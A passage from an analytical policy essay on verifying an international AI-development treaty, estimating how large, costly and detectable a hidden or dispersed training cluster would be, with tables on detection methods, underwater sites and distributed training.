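These times could be too long. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use, and 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's speed compared with the 16-bit arithmetic used here. With both changes, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. But the table covers only a single successful run, and developers also need chips for experiments and for operating finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes both in its estimates of developers' computing use. If the final run received a third of the cluster's time, 10,000 H100s would need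 about 2.4 years to reach 10^26 FLOP under the table's assumptions.

Such a cluster could easily break a strict treaty, but it would be far behind the frontier of AI development. In 12 days it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But Epoch AI projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. The hidden cluster would need most of a year for a run of that size, while Colossus 2 could finish one in a few days.

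A violator therefore gains less than the size of the violation suggests. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so a government gains little by secretly reproducing one. It benefits only if its own model can do something the permitted ones can't. At first, this might take much more than 10^24 FLOP, unless the permitted models refuse the work the government wants done and it has no other way around the refusal.

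### A small share of the world's computing

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, makes the most developed case that a hidden cluster would progress slowly. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under the plan, the United States and China place nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, instead of freezing development as the MIRI draft does.

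In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. Legal research therefore has about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project. If progress depended only on computing power, the secret project would need about 200 days to match one day of legal research.

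The 200 million figure is plausible if growth continues. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the same group's earlier scenario, projected 100 million by December 2027. To reach 200 million from about 20 million at the start of 2026, the stock would have to grow about 2.15-fold each year, slightly less than the 2.25-fold in that forecast.

A supplement to the scenario models how many chips China could divert if it began a year before the deal. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes its main estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing, with 80% confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. The median is 1.5 million, without accounting for later detection. The post calls the modeling a current best guess and says team members had different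 intuitions about it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the hidden share as 1.5%, slightly above the top of that range. It reports that the group calculated a project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. That timeline is one reason the plan has an end date.

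Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That share is more than twice the top of the range for diversion. The two estimates measure different things, since much of the smuggled stock may sit in ordinary Chinese data centers that inspectors would find, and some of the smuggling already appears in court records. The same amount would also be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million H100-equivalents. Still, the comparison suggests that the lower end of the range, 0.1%, depends on the United States tracking chips much better than it has so far.

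Comparing a hidden cluster's computing power with the rest of the world's makes sense under Plan A because legal development continues. A violator must compete with companies that have hundreds of times its computing power and keep releasing better models. Under a treaty that stops development, the violator would have no such competitors, and a cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in two months, whatever its share of the world's chips.

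A co-author of *AI 2040* writes in the discussion of the scenario that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain more under a stricter plan that dismantled the chip supply chain. By 2040, such a project might have improved its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude since 2030 and be a few years from automating AI research.

The commenter who raised the five-year lifespan of chips disagreed. He thought that even a very capable AI would need factories and robots to change the balance of power, and that in a world without much advanced computing, other countries would notice them being built. Under Plan A, by contrast, the violator could use a secretly trained AI to seize existing large data centers and an existing robot industry. On this view, the benefit of a hidden cluster depends partly on how much computing and robotics the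 treaty allows elsewhere.

### Better algorithms

The benefit also depends on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues' threefold yearly reduction in computing needs is at the low end of published estimates, which range up to sixtyfold, according to Barnett. The next table shows how many H100s a violator would need to match a present-day 10^26 FLOP run in 293 days.

| Years of progress | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
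|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 170 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | Fewer than 1 |

At the lower rate, the cost of the hidden cluster needed for a given capability falls from about $700 million to about $100 million in two years. At the higher rate, a treaty based on counting chips would soon stop working. In the payoff model, algorithmic progress lowers c for a fixed goal or raises B for a fixed cluster.

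These rates come from a period of open competition and rapidly growing computing power, and a treaty would probably slow them. A secret project would have to make many of its own discoveries with few chips for experiments. *AI 2040* suggests that a project with 100,000 chips could make its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient over ten years, an average improvement of only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Its chips would then do the work of 1 million to 10 million chips using the original methods, equivalent to one to nine copies of Colossus 2. Even such slow progress could matter if legal development had stopped for the whole decade.

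One reader of *Additional research for Plan A* argued that computing power might not limit a secret project at all. If a human brain performs about one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million brains' worth of AI, given the right algorithm. The reply was that algorithms can spread to a secret project but computing power cannot. Plan A therefore lets legal computing grow and tries to hold algorithms back.

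Plan A also requires companies to publish their new algorithms, including those that regulators then ban. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a violator could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the banned algorithms together. The owner of a hidden cluster would benefit from publication by getting the results of legal research without paying for the experiments. Keeping the algorithms secret would avoid this problem but make it harder for governments to check what rivals had discovered. The MIRI draft instead restricts the research itself, so there are fewer discoveries to publish or steal.

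### Stolen models

A violator could also steal a finished model and avoid most of the training. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that the motives for such theft had been limited until recently but were growing. The leading models now offer an advantage in cyberattacks, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available to outsiders, so a government that wanted to know what it could do would have to steal it. Lohn lists training methods, staff know-how and chips as other possible targets.

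A violator that stole a trained model could use a hidden cluster to run it instead of training its own. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, as Barnett notes, and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. At $20,000 each, even 100 chips would cost $2 million.

The thief might want to train the model further, for example to remove its safeguards or teach it military tasks. The MIRI draft caps such training at 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilization, 100 H100s would reach that cap in 29 days, and 16 H100s, which the draft allows outside declared sites, would reach it in six months.

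Stealing a model brings little benefit if it is only slightly better than what the violator can already use legally. Barnett is most concerned about models that can do AI research, because they could improve algorithms without another large training run. A small hidden cluster with a stolen model of this kind might achieve more than a much larger cluster that started from scratch.

Copying also lets a violator keep the benefit of a hidden cluster that inspectors find only after it has trained a model. Inspectors can seize the chips, but they can't reliably confirm that the violator has deleted every copy of the model. The violator can run any surviving copy on a handful of chips elsewhere, so the other parties would have to search for far smaller clusters than the one they had just found.

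## How likely a hidden cluster is to be found

The third premise of the displacement argument also depends on the detection probability p, which the invented example set at 0.15 for a hidden cluster. No published study measures p for a concealed AI site, so an estimate has to start from the signals a data center gives off and how small a site can be before each signal is too weak to detect. Most of the evidence comes from data centers whose owners were not hiding them. It puts an upper limit on how well these methods can be expected to find hidden sites, because a method that misses an ordinary data center will also miss a concealed one of the same size.

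### What satellite images show

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping large AI data centers lists three features that together set one apart: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the power that chips use ends up as heat. The institute can estimate how much power a site uses by counting the fans and measuring their width. After some tuning of the model, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure, where it had one.

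Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how small a cluster can be before its cooling equipment looks ordinary. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat from a building of only about 2,000 square meters. Removing that heat takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual at small buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents usually uses an air-cooled chiller like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

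The main test of the 10 MW limit used the Data Center Classifier, a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every site above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

This is thin evidence for a sharp limit. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might begin to fail anywhere in that range. A classifier that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW is also weaker evidence if the sample was small. With ten large sites, a classifier that finds only 74% of such sites would get a perfect score one time in twenty. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests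 on this single analysis. They write that it shows detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site that a better-funded search could find.

If a program searches a whole country and wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts have 1,000 false alarms to check while looking for one hidden cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings and are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI.

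### Searches for real data centers

Searchers have to find a building before they can run a classifier on an image of it. Epoch AI's searches usually begin with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, so they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

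On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its coverage in November 2025 was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten use this older figure. Epoch AI, a small institute working mostly from public sources, roughly tripled its coverage in about a year. It concentrates on the largest sites, covers the United States best and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, so the remaining 54% does not measure how much computing power can escape a search.

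The sites Epoch AI has trouble finding are more relevant to a hidden cluster. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 MW. A 100 MW site can power about 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the size at which Clymer's program still worked. A few large buildings also lack the usual visible equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans on the outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. A search that starts from announcements and permit applications also has far fewer leads when the owner publishes nothing.

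The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two large sites whose locations were already public. One is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In May 2024, five months before the official announcement, images showed only storage units and two fenced construction yards. By the day before the announcement, the site's outline was visible. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not seem close to complete until August.

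The other site is xAI's Colossus, in Memphis. The study compared the sizes of its substations and correctly inferred that a new one would supply about 150 MW. Photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 had shown 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although the permits on offer covered only 15. In both places, images worked well for testing an owner's claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, since even very large ones may look too generic. Under a treaty, satellite images would therefore be more reliable for checking declared sites than for finding hidden ones. They would be most likely to reveal a hidden site during construction, when the ground changes from one image to the next.

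### Heat and electricity

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared satellites, which record heat, particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because chips run and need cooling around the clock.

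Until recently the images were too coarse for this. A pixel in a thermal image from the Landsat-8 satellite covers 100 by 100 meters, five times the area of the 10 MW building that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the same building would fill about 160 pixels. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that such images show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says a future group of satellites could revisit a place up to 20 times a day.

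These are a seller's claims about known sites that a customer wants to watch. Nobody has established how small an unknown cluster could be and still stand out by its heat. Thermal images are unlikely to reveal clusters much smaller than ordinary images can, because many factories are warm around the clock and a small cluster gives off no more heat than a supermarket's refrigeration.

Electricity records offer a similar signal. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, but a data center's consumption is high and nearly constant. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but that doesn't identify an AI cluster, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 1 MW,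 the possible matches also include hotels, cold-storage warehouses and large supermarkets, and at 100 kilowatts they include millions of American businesses.

Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a cluster would try to prevent. Utility records don't cover sites that generate their own power. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, economists already use electricity consumption to check official economic statistics, but detecting small violations may require more precise measurements.

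### Purchases, employees and spies

A data center needs many specialized components besides chips, and their sellers keep records. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared sites using suppliers' public statements and confidential documents. Customs data could also show key components crossing a border. These records are most useful for finding large projects, since a 100 MW site needs industrial equipment from a limited group of suppliers. A 1 MW site may need only one or two ordinary chillers, and an investigator could learn almost nothing from an order that small. The chips themselves are more distinctive, but the smuggling that Epoch AI studied shows that they can disappear despite sales records.

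People are the other main source. Baker and colleagues note that social media posts and local news can reveal unexplained construction. Koopmanschap and Barten expect less of this information from smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. If each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing the project, whether by talking to a foreign government or by carelessness, the annual chance of exposure would be 5% for 50 people, 14% for 150 and 39% for 500, the staff sizes in the cost estimates. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the real chance could be much lower in a country that punishes leaks severely. The calculation also assumes that employees' chances of exposing the project are independent, though they would share the same guards, screening and loyalties.

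A spy needs access to only one person who knows about the cluster. Informants and intelligence agencies exposed Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical surveillance cheap and flood governments with disinformation and noise. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, so sources may also become harder to reach.

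Intercepting communications is less promising. During training, the distinctive traffic passes between servers inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten write that traffic on the outside connection is modest and irregular, and that a violator could eliminate it. The size of the site makes little difference to how well interception would work.

### Inspecting suspect sites

Challenge inspections are visits to places that a government has not declared. An inspector who enters the right building can recognize racks of AI chips whether there are 100 or 100,000, so a cluster's size hardly limits this method. The difficulty is choosing which building to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a hidden cluster looked like a data center above 10 MW and inspectors visited 100 of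 those at random each year, their annual chance of finding it would be between 8% and 30%. If it could be any data center above 0.1 MW, the chance would be at most 1%. If it looked like an ordinary commercial building, inspectors would have to choose among millions of similar buildings.

Random visits are therefore a poor way to search. Inspections are most useful for proving a suspicion raised by another source, and Baker and colleagues recommend combining them with satellite images and open-source information. Baker adds that inspectors should be able to look for undeclared items at places that supposedly only store chips, in case someone is running the chips there.

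Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, and seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground machinery. But the sensors have to be close to the machinery, so Koopmanschap and Barten class them as a tool for confirming suspected sites.

### What concealment changes

Koopmanschap and Barten rated the three main physical methods at four cluster sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. They rated each method first for a site whose owner doesn't try to hide it, then for a concealed one.

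| Method | Site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Not concealed | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellite images | Concealed | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Images from aircraft | Not concealed | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Images from aircraft | Concealed | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power records | Not concealed | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
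| Power records | Concealed | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

They conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They describe the effects of concealment as under-investigated and very uncertain. Being unable to rule out such a site does not mean that hiding one is likely to succeed, since the same would be true whether its chance of staying hidden was 5% or 95%.

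The ratings imply that all three physical methods fail to detect a concealed cluster of 10,000 chips, so p, the probability of finding one, depends mainly on information from people and purchases. The success of methods that use this information is also the hardest to measure.

Using several methods together should raise p, but by less than if the methods were independent. Suppose satellite images, infrared images and power records each have a 30% chance of revealing a site within a year. If they were independent, at least one would succeed 66% of the time. But all three depend on the power the cluster draws, so they tend to miss the same sites. Suppose half of the possible sites are too small for any of the three to work, and each method has an independent 60% chance of revealing a site in the other half. Each method's average is still 30%, but the combined chance is only 47%. If all three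 methods always revealed the same sites, the combined chance would be 30%.

Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent because a cluster in an ordinary-looking building may still use a suspicious amount of power. This is a good argument for disguised clusters, but a cluster small enough to need no unusual cooling equipment also has less unusual power use. Other methods fail together for political reasons. A closed government can refuse flights over its territory, withhold utility records, silence whistleblowers and turn inspectors away. Satellites, foreign suppliers' records and spies can be used without its permission, so adding one of them to a set of cooperative measures should help more than adding another cooperative measure.

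### Data centers on the seabed

Underwater data centers, one proposed hiding place, would defeat several of these methods. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) reviewed existing projects and asked whether an underwater data center could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They then made rough physical calculations of what outsiders could detect, but did no tests at sea.

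Existing projects are far smaller. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, which drew 240 kW. Teague and colleagues estimate that the cluster they considered would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any whose operation outsiders have verified. They consider supplying the power and cooling feasible, but maintenance is a severe problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common repairs require a technician to unplug or clean a part by hand, so a violator would need either difficult underwater work or a lot of spare equipment.

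The study's findings differ by detection method:

- **Heat:** In most open coastal water, the warming at the surface would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3°C to 0.5°C. In a calm lake or inlet it would be roughly 0.7°C to 2.4°C, which is large enough to notice.
- **Sound:** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local power supply. A floating sensor could probably detect the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. It would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.
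- **Radar and visible light:** Neither can show a working cluster at the depths of current projects, about 35 meters. Both can show the shipyards and vessels involved in building one. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 could install the necessary power cable.

Active sonar from a small underwater vehicle could confirm what a suspicious object was, but an alert navy might notice the vehicle. Teague and colleagues suggest that parties agree in advance to host underwater sensors and surveys, partly because refusing would raise suspicion.

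Teague and colleagues conclude that other governments would be much more likely to detect an underwater cluster during construction or maintenance than from its normal operation. A cable laid before monitoring began would give no warning, though repair ships might still draw attention later. They consider underwater sites a much harder option than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings on land, where technicians can reach the machines. A land site may be easier to detect once it is running, but they think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea probably offsets this.

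### Detection over time

Other governments can keep looking for as long as a hidden cluster exists, so p builds up month by month, as it does with repeated audits of a declared site. A 2% monthly chance comes to about 22% after one year and 38% after two, if each month's chance is independent of the others. In practice, a site that has escaped notice for a year is probably better hidden than average. The last column of the next table shows a case in which half of all sites have a 4% monthly chance of discovery and the other half can't be found, so the average in the first month is again 2%.

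| Time | Every site at 2% a month | Half at 4%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 11% |
| 1 year | 22% | 19% |
| 2 years | 38% | 31% |
| 3 years | 52% | 38% |

The last column never passes 50%, however long the search lasts. Repeating a method that cannot detect a particular site does not make finding that site more likely, so a search that lasts for years needs new methods as well as more time.

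A reasonable guess is that a concealed site of 10,000 H100-equivalents has a 2% chance of being found each month, which implies an average wait of 50 months. By comparison, Western agencies found Fordow less than four years after Iran resumed tunneling there, but one discovery cannot establish a rate, and the plants that nobody found are missing from the record. A monthly chance of 6% seems plausible for a site of 100,000, where physical methods still partly work and more people know about the project, and 0.5% seems plausible for a site of 1,000.

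A larger cluster is easier to find in any given month, which raises p, but it finishes the same training sooner, which lowers p. The next table combines the three monthly guesses with the training times for chips running at 40% of their rated speed. It assumes building takes 6, 18 and 30 months. The two longer periods match the range the Federation of American Scientists gives for most data centers, from concept to opening.

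| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Found before 10^24 FLOP | Found before 10^26 FLOP | Found before 10^26 FLOP if the site is ready when the search begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 40% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 43% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 85% | 6% |

If a cluster still has to be built, a large site's faster training does not make up for its longer and more visible construction. A violator aiming for 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would do best with a small site. For a 10^26 FLOP run on a cluster that is already complete when the search begins, a large site is better, because the largest needs to stay hidden for only 29 days, compared with almost eight years for the smallest. A treaty body would therefore have to look for large sites before the treaty takes effect or immediately after. It could take longer to look for small sites only if the treaty's training limit were high.

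In the invented example, a detection probability of 23.3% was enough to deter hiding. Most of the figures for new sites exceed that, but they depend heavily on the guessed monthly chances of discovery. For the 10,000-chip site, present evidence can't rule out a monthly chance a third as high as the guessed 2%, or three times as high. The site's chance of discovery before it reaches 10^26 FLOP would then be 17% or 82%, instead of 43%.

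The table also counts a discovery on the last day of training as timely. If other governments need three months to confirm a suspicion and agree on a response, discoveries in the last three months of the project don't count toward p. For a new 10,000-chip site running a 10^24 FLOP training run, this lowers the chance of a timely discovery from 31% to 26%. For a 1,000-chip site doing the same run, it falls from about 3% to 2%. These numbers are for one site working alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies training spread across several sites as a threat that the draft agreement did not sufficiently address.

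## Splitting a hidden cluster into many small sites

The detection estimates so far assume that a hidden cluster occupies a single site. A violator could instead spread the chips over many small sites and connect them through the internet. Each site would use too little power for satellites or utilities to detect. A site below the MIRI draft's 16-chip registration limit might look lawful to an inspector who found it. The network as a whole would still be illegal, but, as MIRI later conceded, the owner of one such site could deny doing anything forbidden.

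### Training over ordinary internet connections

Ordinary training exchanges gradients after every step and relies on data-center connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over household connections of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

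Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for dozens or hundreds of steps, then sends out the total change in its weights. The network averages the changes from all the sites and updates the shared model, and every site starts again from the new version. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their test of traffic limits. Its inventors found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

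Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained together over the internet, compressing their updates more than 146-fold. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, which is close to the MIRI draft's limit for an unregistered set. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of what the draft allows for any training run.

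On standard tests the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in an ordinary data center on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training data, so the similar scores don't show that dispersed training works as well as training in one place. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

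### What dispersal would cost

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how much further a violator could take these methods. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator that extrapolates the efficiency losses measured in published experiments to larger networks and searches for the cheapest hardware that can complete a given amount of training. The simulator limits each site to 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbps connection, and the whole run to about two years.

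The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, training methods and spending. If they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips and more money will overtake one who started early. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year, methods by 50% and spending by 3%, which would raise the limit to 740 days. A treaty that slows progress therefore makes long, slow training runs more worthwhile.

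The simulator outputs two measures of compute. Raw compute subtracts the losses from dispersal, giving the amount of training in a single well-connected cluster that would have the same effect. Quality-adjusted compute also accounts for how well the model's size suits the amount of training. It is the compute a developer with one cluster and a free choice of model size would need to train an equally good model.

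| Raw compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | $91 million | 26% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row slightly overshoots its target, so its quality-adjusted figure is above 10^24. At 10^25, Rahman estimates that dispersed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. Most of the increase comes from lower efficiency, since a network that is 37% efficient needs 2.7 times as many chips.

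From the first row to the last, the cost rises about 2,400-fold, but the quality-adjusted compute rises only 16-fold. A government could therefore break a treaty with a low limit cheaply by dispersing its hardware, though this would be a very poor way to build a model near the frontier. The hardware for a run at the MIRI draft's limit costs less than many houses in San Francisco, so the price would not deter any government.

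On the earlier estimates, a single hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents costs about $100 million in all and could do 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training in about 20 months. The most expensive network costs $3.8 billion for the same quality-adjusted result. The two estimates rest on different assumptions about prices and chip speeds, but these can hardly explain a nearly fortyfold difference in cost. Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings suggest that satellites and power records already fail to find a concealed site of 1,000. Going down to 16 chips per site would therefore do little more to hide the chips physically. The main advantage would be legal, because a violator would not have to explain a set that small if inspectors found it.

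Rahman also finds that costs rise much less steeply if the sites can be larger. Thousands of tiny sites are the least efficient way to disperse a cluster, so a treaty body would also need to prepare for fewer, larger ones.

### Why efficiency falls as sites multiply

The simulator multiplies several losses together. Waiting many steps between exchanges lets the copies diverge, which wastes 2% to 10% of the work in the runs that Rahman modeled. Compression loses about 1%. The largest loss comes from the number of copies, which can leave between 15% and 90% of the work.

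The copies learn from different data, so each moves toward a slightly different solution. Rahman compares them to two people descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on top of the hill between them. More copies mean more differences to average out. Each copy also sees a smaller share of the data between exchanges, so its updates are noisier.

Epoch AI estimates that splitting a cluster across eight sites is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster. Rahman's simulator gives heavier penalties. In the 3.8 × 10^25 row, where the network has several hundred sites, it implies about 6.6 times as much computing, compared with about 3.5 times under Epoch AI's rule. This supports Rahman's statement that the extrapolations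 usually err on the pessimistic side.

Experiments published since Rahman's paper, mostly on small models, confirm the penalty. In *LACCO* (2026), the loss (average prediction error) of a DiLoCo-trained model with 134 million weights rose from 2.94 with two copies to 3.14 with 16. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports experiments with up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million weights. The loss was 16.5% higher than in standard training, and a better way of merging the copies reduced the gap to 9.7%. Such percentages understate the penalty, because lowering the loss by even a few percent usually takes much more computing.

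The penalty may shrink as methods improve. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) traced part of it to the rule each site uses to turn its data into weight changes. Choosing a different rule reduced the degradation by as much as 6% at 96 copies. The paper also found that dispersed training came closer to standard training as models and datasets grew. Rahman assumes this trend holds for models far larger than anyone has tested.

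Memory limits cause the rest of the gap between raw and quality-adjusted compute. In the simplest arrangement, every site must hold the whole model, so adding sites doesn't allow a larger model. The extra compute goes into training on more data than a model of that size can use well. In the 10^26 row, the model receives about 50 times as much training as would be best for its size. Splitting each copy between sites allows a larger model and keeps the number of copies down, which is why efficiency recovers in that row. However, the sites must then exchange intermediate results over slow connections.

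Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh when the imbalance is modest. Developers often train a small model for longer than the formula's optimum because a small model is cheaper to run afterward. But that doesn't justify an imbalance of a factor of 50. A run of that length would also need tens of trillions of words or word fragments of good, unrepeated text, which is more than developers have collected from the open web.

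### Limiting memory and tracking chips

This work led MIRI to cap the memory of an unregistered set at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft originally limited only a set's speed. But chips of the same speed can have different amounts of memory, so a set with plenty of memory could hold a larger model without exceeding the speed limit.

According to Rahman, the cap lowers the largest model that an unregistered site can train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. A 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more, a smaller increase than in MIRI's first announcement, which said that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of training frontier-scale models. Few honest owners would have to register, since ordinary research workstations and eight-chip servers are well below the limit.

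A 50% increase would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to about $46 million, which would not deter a large government. The number of sites matters more, because each one could be discovered. The cap would not change the hardware cost of a 10^24 or 10^26 run, because the cheapest hardware found with the simulator for each already fits within the cap.

Rahman rates this and five other countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments:

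| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

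These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. None of the six gets a high rating against a government, the kind of violator the displacement argument is mainly about.

Chip tracking works better against dispersal than against a single hidden site because a dispersed network is less efficient and so needs more chips. Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a request to which only one particular chip can respond correctly, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the response limits how far away that chip can be. If thousands of chips stopped responding, that would also be a warning. Today's chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers can add it only to those with suitable built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a related tool, a counter inside each chip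 that records how much work it does, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to get into enough chips.

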